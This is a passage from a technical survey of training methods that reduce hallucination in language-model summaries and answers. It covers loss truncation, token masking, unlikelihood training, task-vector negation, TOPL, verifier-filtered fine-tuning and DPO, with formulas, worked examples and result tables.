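2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff above which a chosen share c of them lies. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so that it doesn't change the weights.

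Kang and Hashimoto also proved a guarantee. Let d be the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the references, which is 0 if no classifier could tell them apart better than chance and 1 if a classifier could always do so. Then

d² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

where KL measures how far the model is from the references that remain after dropping the share c. A model that can't produce 10% of the references has an infinite log loss, so the ordinary loss guarantees nothing about it. If training drops exactly that 10% and the model fits the rest perfectly, d is at most √0.21, or 0.46. (The true distance is 0.1, so the bound is loose.) The guarantee concerns resemblance to the references, though, and not faithfulness to the source. In their test on Gigaword, raters found the new headlines as factually accurate as the reference headlines, about a third of which need facts that the text doesn't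 contain.

*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* tested the method with BART, a summarisation model, on five datasets. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition missing from the source. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs after each kind of training.

| Dataset | Standard loss | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers | Unsupported sentences removed | Whole examples removed |
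|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DM | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

The middle column shows the results of setting the cutoff by the loss on names and numbers alone. A reference's average loss is only weakly linked to its faithfulness because most of its words are ordinary ones, which outweigh the few that matter. After one pass through the Cochrane data, the average loss was 0.65 for bad examples and 0.44 for good ones, but 1.59 for unsupported names and numbers and 0.33 for supported ones. The new cutoff halved the hallucination rate on Cochrane and ASSET. It failed on XSum, where unsupported names had a lower loss than supported ones (0.95 against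 1.35). The starting model had already been fine-tuned on XSum, so it had probably learned to predict the unsupported names.

As results on Cochrane improved, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell from 44.7 with the standard loss to 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the cutoff by names and numbers. Some drop is desirable when the references contain invented material, but a drop of about half suggests that the model also left out supported content.

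On CNN/DM, deleting only the unsupported sentences worked far better than deleting whole examples. It kept 285,160 of the 287,113 examples, compared with 187,465 when whole examples were deleted, and raised ROUGE from 29.9 to 34.5. Each XSum reference is a single sentence, so on that dataset the two methods remove nearly the same data and give nearly the same result. Both methods require checking each reference against its source, which loss truncation was meant to avoid.

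### Masking unsupported words

Once there is such a check, training can leave out single words. The loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | D, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for an unsupported token and 1 for any other. In the Gigaword headline about Microsoft's new system, masking "Thursday" removes the reward for learning to end headlines with a day. The model still trains on the rest of the headline.

Masking doesn't lower the probability of "Thursday", so any habit from earlier training stays. It also doesn't teach the model what to write instead. The headline could have ended after "Businesses", but the reference doesn't end there.

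*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) used an error detector to find unsupported words in XSum references and masked them in the training loss. A BART model trained this way on 50,000 examples wrote more factual summaries than models trained with the standard loss or with loss truncation. Part of the evaluation used the same detector, which favours the model trained with its masks.

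A word's own loss can replace the detector. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 with the highest-loss words excluded from the loss. Factual consistency improved, and the summaries didn't copy more from the articles. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) can instead delete unsupported names from the references, so the model trains on text without them, but this may leave a sentence ungrammatical.

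### Masking wrong answers in VeriFY

A mask can also cover a whole stage of an answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, present VeriFY, a way to teach a model to check what it answers from memory. Each training example records five stages:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a second question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the first question or asking about something that the answer implies.
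3. The model answers the second question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, now with the second question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the record ends with the answer, and otherwise with a refusal.

After training, the model writes all of these stages itself. Altinisik and colleagues kept only records in which a right first answer led to a verdict of agreement or a wrong one to a verdict of disagreement. The records with wrong answers teach the model when to refuse, but the standard loss would also teach it the wrong answers. *Minimal masking* therefore sums the loss only over stages without an error:

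L = −Σ_(j: Hⱼ = 0) Σ_(t in stage j) log p(t | question, everything before t)

Hⱼ is 1 if stage j contains a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The wrong answers stay in the input so the model can learn how to react to them. *Span masking* is more conservative and leaves out everything up to the end of the last wrong stage.

These are the results for Gemma 2, a Google model, in its version with 9 billion parameters, as percentages of the questions in TriviaQA:

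| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

The records accounted for most of the drop in wrong answers, with or without a mask. Both kinds of masking gave more right answers than no masking on all eight models, but also more wrong answers on five of them. On those five, between 53% and 64% of the extra answers from minimal masking were right. Minimal masking seems to have made these models answer more often at low confidence, and changing the threshold for refusing might have had the same effect.

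Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training without masks reinforces false answers. A strong effect should make wrong answers more common without masks, but that happened only on the two Llama models and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Masking is still a sensible precaution, since it requires no extra work once the labels exist.

### Gradient ascent and unlikelihood

Training a model to give unsupported words a lower probability requires examples in which those words are labeled. In summary A of Pam's chat, the labels would mark the words about Robert providing the address. The four summaries come from a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared three ways of using such labels. In each, the unfaithful summaries get a weight ε between 0 and 1, called the negative weight, and the faithful ones get the weight 1 − ε.

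For a faithful summary, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both use the standard loss on every token. For an unfaithful one they count only the set H of unsupported tokens:

gradient ascent: L = ε Σ_(x in H) log p(x)

unlikelihood: L = −ε Σ_(x in H) log(1 − p(x))

Here p(x) is the token's probability. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the standard loss, so training lowers p(x) as far as it can. Unlikelihood instead raises the probability that the model writes a different token.

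Both losses fall as p, the probability of the unsupported word, falls. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit, so it can always reduce its loss further. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) if we leave out ε, has a minimum of zero and is already down to about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

The gradients make the difference exact. Let z be the token's logit. Under softmax, p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

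gradient ascent: d(log p)/dz = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

unlikelihood: d(−log(1 − p))/dz = (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p

| Probability of the unsupported token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent changes the logits only slightly when the model is very likely to make an error, and much more when the error is already very unlikely. Unlikelihood does the reverse. In a toy model with two tokens that each start at a probability of 0.5, ten steps of subtracting the gradient from the logits lower the unwanted token's probability to 4.6% under unlikelihood and to about one in 86 million under gradient ascent. After those ten steps, gradient ascent is still changing the logits at almost its maximum rate.

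Continuing to lower the probability of an already unlikely word damages a real model, because the model uses the same weights in every context. After "Robert agreed to help by", the word "providing" may already be too unlikely to be generated, but gradient ascent keeps changing weights that the model also uses for sentences in which "providing" is right.

Neither loss teaches the model what to write instead. Each raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to the next most likely token, which may also be wrong. The model has to learn the right words from the faithful summaries in the same training run.

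### Contrastive learning and task vectors

Contrastive learning works on whole summaries instead of single words. CLIFF, a 2021 method by Cao and Wang, is a well-known example. They surveyed the errors that summarisers commonly make and corrupted reference summaries to match, for instance by swapping names or by masking part of a sentence and having a model fill the gap. Training then separates the faithful summaries from the corrupted ones in the model's internal representation, much as the triplet loss does for a verifier. A common form of contrastive loss is

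L = −log [ e^(s(a, b)/τ) / ( e^(s(a, b)/τ) + Σₙ e^(s(a, n)/τ) ) ]

where a and b are the vectors of two faithful summaries of the same source, n runs over the unfaithful ones, s is similarity and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, s(a, b) is 0.8 and there is one unfaithful summary. The loss is 0.69 if that summary is just as similar to a, and 0.13 if its similarity is only 0.6. Such a loss can't teach a model to write, so it has to accompany the standard one.

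A contrastive loss doesn't show which words made a summary unfaithful. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a word-level version would need a correct word to compare with each wrong one, and their data didn't include these correct words.

Task vector negation changes the weights by arithmetic. One copy of the model trains on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. Subtracting the original weights θ from each gives two task vectors, τ₊ and τ₋, and the final model has the weights

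θ + (1 − ε)τ₊ − ετ₋

If fine-tuning one copy of the model on faithful summaries raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and fine-tuning another copy on unfaithful summaries raises it from 1.0 to 1.2, then with ε = 0.3 the final weight is 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.22. Trying other values of ε requires no further training.

Both copies also learn things unrelated to faithfulness, such as the usual length and tone of a summary, and the subtraction weakens this shared part. If the shared part is s, the final model keeps (1 − ε)s − εs = (1 − 2ε)s, which is 40% of s when ε is 0.3 and nothing when ε is 0.5. Weights don't combine quite this neatly in practice, but the calculation suggests why a large ε should hurt the final model.

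### A comparison on 111,897 summaries

Huang and colleagues had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles from CNN/DM and XSum and chats from SAMSum. GPT-4o compared each summary with its source, wrote out its reasoning and listed the exact spans that the source did not support. Of the 111,897 summaries, the 64,219 in which it found no such spans became the faithful examples, and the other 47,678 became the unfaithful ones.

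Small models made many more errors. On SAMSum, GPT-4o flagged 83% of the summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 30% of those by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the flagged summaries, 43% of the tokens from the 1-billion-parameter model were unsupported, compared with 23% from the 8-billion-parameter model.

Each model then trained for one pass on the combined data. The baseline used only the faithful summaries. The main measure was G-Eval, in which GPT-4o rates a summary's consistency with its source from 1 to 5. These are the scores on SAMSum:

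| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

For Llama 3.1, unlikelihood closed 40% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, task vector negation 43% and gradient ascent 14%. The difference between the scores for unlikelihood (4.749) and task vector negation (4.760) is too small to interpret without margins of error, which were not given.

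Across the four models and three datasets, unlikelihood raised the G-Eval score by an average of 0.16, task vector negation by 0.07 and gradient ascent by 0.03. Unlikelihood scored highest in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. Task vector negation scored below the baseline on all three datasets for the smallest model, so it is a risky choice for a small generator.

Gradient ascent was the most sensitive to the negative weight, as expected from the gradients. It helped slightly at a weight of ε = 0.01, where an unsupported word counts only 1/99 as much as a word in a faithful summary. Larger weights made the model worse and eventually left it unable to write coherent text. Task vector negation worked at moderate weights (the table uses 0.3), but three of the four models got worse at large ones. Unlikelihood gave steady gains at weights up to 0.7 (the table uses 0.5), so it is the best starting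 point for someone who can't test many settings.

### What the scores leave out

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the final score doesn't reflect any kind of error that GPT-4o consistently overlooks. If it finds nothing wrong with an unfaithful summary, training raises the probability of every word in that summary, including the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues call the accuracy of the labels an open question. GPT-4o's modest F1 on RAGTruth, whose own labels are incomplete, suggests that its labels here contain mistakes too.

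AlignScore, the small verifier, is a partial check because it was not used for the labelling. After unlikelihood training, AlignScore scores rose for every model on every dataset, for example from 0.900 to 0.918 for Llama 3.1 on SAMSum. The gain is therefore unlikely to reflect only GPT-4o's preferences, though no people rated the summaries.

The study doesn't measure usefulness, even in the appendix. Such a measure could help reveal omissions like the one in the summaries of Pam's chat. The summaries after gradient ascent and unlikelihood training are fully faithful but, unlike the baseline summary, leave out why Pam needs help. The SAMSum prompt asked for two sentences, so the summaries couldn't shrink to almost nothing, but they could become vaguer.

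A third metric, BARTScore, is described by Huang and colleagues as the log probability that a separate model assigns to the source when given the summary. Task vector negation lowered it for all four models on both SAMSum and CNN/DM, while unlikelihood raised it in six of those eight cases. Huang and colleagues suspect that the metric doesn't suit models trained to lower token probabilities, and they draw no conclusions from it. However, a score computed in that direction would also fall if a summary carried less of its source, so the drop is a reason to test coverage properly.

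Huang and colleagues also made no comparison with preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

### Training the generator as an error detector

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California compared unlikelihood training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, and with their own method, TOPL.

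TOPL never pushes on the probability of a word. It trains the generator to recognise errors, much like the token classifier LettuceDetect, and then discards the classifier:

1. Take summaries with errors inserted on purpose, and label each token as correct or corrupted. The training data, from a collection called FAVA, had 2.9 million tokens, a third of them corrupted.
2. Add a small trainable correction to the weights of the lower and middle layers (the first 30 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3). Fit a classifier on top of those layers, and train both with cross-entropy to predict the labels.
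3. Throw the classifier away, merge the correction into the weights and let the model write as usual.

It isn't obvious that this should change what the model writes. The explanation offered in the paper depends on the form of the correction, known as low-rank adaptation or LoRA. If h is the vector that enters a layer and W the layer's weights, the output becomes

h′ = Wh + α Σᵢ vᵢ (cᵢ · h)

with only a few pairs of vectors cᵢ and vᵢ, four in these experiments, and a constant α. The product cᵢ · h works as a detector, and vᵢ is the direction in which the layer's output moves when the detector responds. A detector that responds to signs of an unsupported word would therefore move the model's internal state whenever those signs appear, including while it writes.

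Measurements fit this account. The detectors separated good tokens from bad ones with an average AUROC of 0.75 after TOPL and 0.63 after standard fine-tuning (0.5 is chance). Moving the model's internal state further in the direction linked to correct tokens made the summaries more factual, up to a point. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues don't claim that the better detectors cause the better summaries.

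Three models trained on FAVA were tested on documents from 11 other datasets. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported it.

| Training | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
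| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

Unlikelihood training beat DPO on two of the three models, but its average score was almost the same as standard fine-tuning's (0.844 against 0.843). On held-out FAVA documents, it scored slightly below standard fine-tuning for all three models. These results do not show the clear advantage that Huang and colleagues found.

TOPL had the best average, 0.858. Its largest lead was on Qwen3, but Qwen3 also became more factual than it had been before training when the labels were random, so part of its gain did not come from recognising errors. Llama and Gemma got much worse with random labels, as expected if the labels matter. Training Qwen3 only on correct tokens was clearly worse than training it on similar numbers of correct and incorrect tokens, although the exact ratio made little difference.

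With Gemma, TOPL's summaries averaged 4.6 sentences, compared with 4.5 after standard fine-tuning and 3.5 before any training, so they were not simply shorter. Nobody measured whether those sentences covered the important facts.

### Synthetic and natural errors

FAVA's labelled errors are synthetic ones inserted into a text, whereas the errors that GPT-4o labelled in the other study are natural ones that models made while trying to summarise correctly.

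Synthetic errors are easy to produce, and their labels are nearly exact because the program that inserts an error can record which words it changed. Each error also comes with a correct version of the text, which contrastive and preference losses require. Huang and colleagues object that synthetic errors often don't resemble the errors models make, and that the common kinds of error differ between domains. They also point out that people tend to prefer summaries by language models to the reference summaries that are usually altered to create synthetic errors.

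Unlikelihood should also learn more from errors that a model fills in, like some of CLIFF's, than from random swaps, because the filled-in errors should be more probable and the gradient on a wrong word's logit equals the word's probability. Suppose someone corrupts a summary of Pam's chat by moving the balloon shop from the city centre to the airport, and the model gives "airport" a probability of 0.0001. The gradient is then 0.0001, so the example teaches almost nothing. A natural error such as "providing", with a probability of perhaps 0.6, gets a gradient of 0.6. Gradient ascent has the opposite problem, because its gradient would be close to its maximum for "airport" and smaller for "providing".

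This could explain why unlikelihood did well on natural errors and poorly on FAVA, but the two studies also differ in their models, judges, baselines and number of trainable weights. Huang and colleagues argued for natural errors but did not compare them with synthetic ones. A fair comparison would use the same model and loss for both kinds of error.

Unlikelihood training does not always help, even when the errors in the training data are natural. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues trained Qwen3 on translations with word-level quality labels and no inserted errors, and unlikelihood did worse than standard fine-tuning on new texts (0.897 against 0.919 on a translation quality score). The translations came from other systems, so Qwen3 may have been unlikely to make the same errors.

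VeriFY's results also suggest that training works best on a model's own mistakes. After training on records written by a Qwen model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters refused only 1.5% of questions, and 79.9% of its answers were right, barely more than the 77.8% before training. With records from a smaller Gemma 2, it refused 16.8% of questions and answered 85.6% of the rest correctly. With its own records, about 88% of its answers were right. The effect may be weaker where a source is supplied, because what counts as an error then depends on the source and not on each model's own knowledge. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 improved even though about 85% of the unfaithful summaries it trained on came from the other three models.

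## Fine-tuning on outputs ranked by a verifier

Unlikelihood training and related methods need labels for individual words, but developers can also train a generator using a verifier's judgments of whole outputs. They sample several candidates for each source, as in re-scoring, and fine-tune the generator on the ones the verifier ranks highest. After fine-tuning, the generator produces one output per request, using no more compute than before.

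### Keeping the outputs that pass

The simplest version is filtered fine-tuning, which discards the outputs that the verifier rejects and trains on the rest with the standard loss. Keeping only the top-ranked of N candidates is called distilling best-of-N, because the generator learns to imitate the output that best-of-N selection would have returned.

The gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the best of the model's five answers to each of 400 requests for a biography. The share of correct claims in biographies of new people rose from 51.0% to 52.5% when Llama 3 judged its own answers, and to 56.3% when the judge was FENCE, a verifier of the same size that had documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge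 Graph.

Santillana (2026), in *Pitwall*, describes a filter for text with a supplied source. Pitwall writes short Formula 1 briefings in English, Spanish and Portuguese from live timing data. Its training texts came from 145 past races, at seven points in each race and in three languages, which makes 3,045 cases:

1. GPT-4o receives the state of the race (positions, gaps, tyres and so on) and writes a briefing.
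2. A language model extracts the claims, and the verifier labels each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
3. The briefing becomes a training text if it has at least one checkable claim and no contradicted ones. A simple check also rejects texts in the wrong language.
4. If a briefing fails, GPT-4o gets two more attempts. If those fail too, a fixed template filled in from the data takes its place.

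The result was 2,494 verified briefings (81.9%) and 551 template texts (18.1%).

The template matters because a filter without a fallback removes hard sources. In the earlier example with clustered errors, where a quarter of the sources were hard, a filter with one candidate per source keeps 83.5% of the easy examples and 31.5% of the hard ones. Hard sources shrink to 11% of the training data, and 71% of the hard examples that the filter keeps are still bad. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) use another fallback in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, training on a refusal when every sample scores badly.

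### What gets past the filter

The rule only excludes claims that the race data contradicts, although Santillana writes that the data supports every claim in the verified briefings. A made-up claim about what a driver said on the radio would probably pass because it fits none of the verifier's ten types of claim, and so would any false claim that the extractor missed. An early extractor based on fixed phrases found at most two claims in texts that made 4 to 15, whereas the language model found 8 to 15. The filter doesn't test for omissions either, since one correct claim is enough.

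Checking texts one at a time could not have caught the most serious failure. Santillana trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on template texts alone and one on the filtered collection. When the data covered six cars, the second copy wrote livelier briefings than the first, and every claim was correct. But when the data contained only the leader and the age of his tyres, it invented pursuing drivers, gaps and tyre types. The template-trained copy made no false claims in either case.

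Santillana attributes this to rich training texts, which teach a style that needs more facts than a sparse source can supply. The same training also made a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model invent drivers. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, used vague phrases instead, so Pitwall uses it but still checks every claim before publication. The audit was small, gave no error rates, and can't explain why Phi-4-mini behaved differently. But it does show that a filtered training set needs to include sparse sources paired with texts that make few claims.

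### Making preference pairs

Filtering discards failed outputs, but the generator can learn what to avoid from a failed output paired with a good one for the same source. Preference training uses both, and each example pairs a preferred output with a rejected one.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten biographies for each of 288 people at a temperature of 1. They scored each biography by its share of correct claims, then paired it with every other biography of the same person and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies give 45 pairs per person, so 288 people give 12,960 pairs, less any ties.

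Scoring by the share of correct claims favours short answers. A biography with four claims, all correct, scores higher than one with 20 claims of which 19 are correct. If the shorter text is preferred in most pairs, the generator can learn to be brief instead of accurate. A developer can prevent this by pairing only candidates with similar numbers of claims, or by choosing pairs so that the longer text is preferred about half the time. Tian and colleagues did neither, so the number of correct claims in their results matters as much as the share.

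### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

Here x is the input, y₊ the preferred output and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability from the model in training, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first log ratio is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred output, and the second is the same for the rejected one. Their difference is the margin. The constant β scales the margin, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

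In the example of Pam's chat, summary B is the preferred output and summary A, which has the address the wrong way round, is the rejected one. If training has raised the log probability of B from −40 to −39 and lowered that of A from −36 to −37, the log ratios are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.2) = −log 0.55, or about 0.60, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the margin was 0.

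With this β, the loss falls to 0.1 only at a margin of about 22.5, compared with 4.5 for β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

The loss is gentler than gradient ascent because its gradient fades as the margin grows. At a margin of 22.5, the gradient is about a fifth of its starting size. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the log probability of B had fallen to −41 and that of A to −39, the margin would again be 2 and the loss 0.60. Both summaries would then be less likely than before, and the lost probability would have gone to texts that no verifier had scored. The probability of the preferred outputs is therefore worth tracking during training.

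### FactTune and FLAME

Tian and colleagues applied their method, FactTune, to answers from memory. In one version, a small checker compared each claim with Wikipedia. A second version used no reference text and scored each claim by the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of the most common answer.

These are the average numbers of claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

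| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sampled answers | 13.47 | 6.49 | 10.68 | 6.22 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.32 | 2.76 | 13.29 | 2.97 |
| FactTune, own confidence | 11.74 | 3.51 | 12.94 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.41 | 6.30 | 9.61 | 6.69 |
| Llama 2 Chat with FactTune, Wikipedia | 20.02 | 4.38 | 11.94 | 6.21 |

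Fine-tuning on outputs ranked against Wikipedia cut the base model's errors by more than half and increased its correct claims, so the improvement didn't come just from shorter answers. Ranking outputs by the model's own confidence was less successful. On biographies, it reduced correct claims as well as errors. With the older Llama 1, 81.9% of this version's claims were correct, slightly more than the Wikipedia version's 81.2%, but it produced only 9.74 correct claims per biography, compared with 14.51.

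The abstract reports error rates 53% and 50% lower than those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's version tuned on human preferences. The published percentages of correct claims imply 47% and 50%. Both pairs of figures compare two differently trained models. Applying FactTune to Llama 2 Chat itself reduced the error rate by only 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions, and these figures are more relevant to anyone starting from a finished chat model. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia version more fluent than the ordinary fine-tuned model in only 33 of 100 cases.

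In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report that both stages of ordinary chat training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, can cause hallucinations. They found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar texts can encourage false claims. Their method changes both stages to take factuality into account, and they report more factual answers with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

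A later test on summaries, which Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) ran alongside their own method in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, supports the concern about human preferences. After preference training on general human ratings of Reddit summaries, BART's AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1, and that of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, fell from 89.6 to 81.5.

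### Masking sentences within a pair

The preferred output in a pair often has fewer false sentences than the rejected one but still has some. For example, the preferred output might have four correct sentences and one false one, while the rejected output has two correct sentences and three false ones. DPO then raises the probability of the false sentence in the preferred output and lowers the probability of the correct sentences in the rejected one.

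*Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves those sentences out of the loss. The first log ratio covers only the correct sentences of the preferred output, and the second covers only the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. In the example, training would raise the probability of four sentences, lower that of three, and ignore the other three. The paper reports large gains in factuality on both familiar and new kinds of questions. It also reports that widening the range of topics in the training data helped more on new questions than increasing the number of questions.

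A sentence can still be too large a unit. For summary A, the loss would lower the probability of the whole sentence about Robert, including the true claim that he agrees to help.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

Pairing nearly identical summaries serves a similar purpose without sentence labels. If two summaries share their opening words, the log ratio of those words is the same in both and cancels, so the training signal comes only from the first difference onwards. The two summaries also tend to have similar lengths.

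Ye and colleagues paired the two most probable summaries from beam search, or the most probable one with a greedily decoded one. They scored both summaries with two lightweight metrics, SummaC and a comparison of sentence meaning between the summary and the source. They kept a pair for training only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which excluded 27% to 37% of the pairs.

The metrics' labels are especially important when the two summaries in a pair are similar. An earlier method assumed that the beam-search summary was always better. With pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries, labeling by that assumption lowered BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 36.3, while using the metrics' labels raised it to 86.1. With pairs of beam-search and randomly sampled summaries, which differ much more, the metrics' labels raised it only to 72.0.

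Requiring the two metrics to agree raised the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it slightly in the other five. The gain was large for BART on XSum (from 78.5 to 86.6 with the two beam-search summaries) and mostly small elsewhere.

The next table shows the results on XSum. GPT-4o mini also compared the summaries with those from the same model before preference training, judging their overall quality, including how informative and readable they were.

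| Generator | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

AlignScore was not one of the metrics used to choose the pairs, so the improvement isn't just an effect of training on the test measure. However, the two newer models gained little and lost most of their quality comparisons. On the Reddit posts, all four models lost more than half of their comparisons. The judge's explanations favoured summaries with more detail. Ye and colleagues consider much of that detail unnecessary, but they didn't measure how many important facts the new summaries left out or have people rate the summaries.

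In the study by Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, however, DPO scored slightly below standard fine-tuning on average. Their training data also paired texts that differed only in their errors, but a program had inserted those errors, whereas Ye and colleagues' pairs came from the generator itself. This may explain part of the difference in results.

### Facts the model does not know

When a model answers from memory, a verified fact can still be bad training data if the model doesn't already know it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer questions without a source and varied the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples much more slowly than the rest, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. This suggests that stopping training early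 would limit the harm.

Kaplan and colleagues describe interference between new and stored facts, but there are several other explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two of them. One is that a model imitates how unfamiliar questions were answered in its training data, so it answers confidently if those answers were confident. The other is that the words of newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

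Xie and colleagues argue that preference training can have the same effect. If someone corrects the errors in an answer and makes the corrected version the preferred one, the corrections may be facts that the model can't reliably recall. Training would then reward the model for stating them, which "could even hurt factuality".

The remedy is to correct some errors and delete others. For each false claim, the generator answers, without seeing any documents, whether the claim is factual. If it answers "true" or "false", it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation. If it answers "unknown", it removes the claim. In one example, a biography wrongly calls Ted Thompson a football coach and gives the wrong date of birth. The generator corrects his occupation and drops the date. FENCE then scores all the original and revised answers, and the highest-scoring ones become the preferred outputs.

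Their comparison of training recipes tests the argument. All the trained versions used FENCE as the judge, and the numbers are averages over 100 biographies.

| Training of Llama 3, 8 billion | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 51.0% |
| Imitating the best of five answers | 21.19 | 16.47 | 56.3% |
| Preferring corrected answers to originals | 20.68 | 14.42 | 58.9% |
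| Pairs of original answers, ranked by score | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.9% |
| Originals and corrected answers, ranked by score | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.4% |
| The same, but with unknown facts deleted | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.4% |

Correcting every error, including those where the right fact was obscure, did not make the model less factual. Adding corrected answers to the originals raised the share of correct claims from 60.9% to 64.4%, and deleting the unknown facts added one more point. This second gain was between 0.8 and 1.3 points with one, three or five preferred answers per prompt, but all three comparisons used the same 100 test prompts. With about 31 claims per biography, chance alone could produce a difference of about one point.

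The results therefore suggest only that avoiding unfamiliar facts in preference training may help a little. They don't show that training on such facts does harm, but they don't refute that argument either, because the gain from removing errors could outweigh some harm. A better test would compare sets of preferred answers that have equal shares of correct claims but different shares of unfamiliar ones. It should also check familiarity more carefully, since asking a model whether it knows something is unreliable.

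Ranking the model's own samples mostly avoids the problem, because the model could already produce every fact in them. But this method can't teach the model a better answer than its best sample.

When the generator is given a source, it can read an unfamiliar fact instead of recalling it, so the finding about new knowledge doesn't carry over directly. A more relevant risk in this setting is the problem Pitwall had with thin sources.

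### When training can replace sampling

Training pays for itself quickly when there are many similar requests. For the biographies, Tian and colleagues generated and scored 2,880 texts. A system that samples four candidates per request writes three extra texts each time, so it reaches the same number of extra texts after 960 requests. (This leaves out the cost of the training itself, and of sampling again whenever the generator or the type of text changes.)

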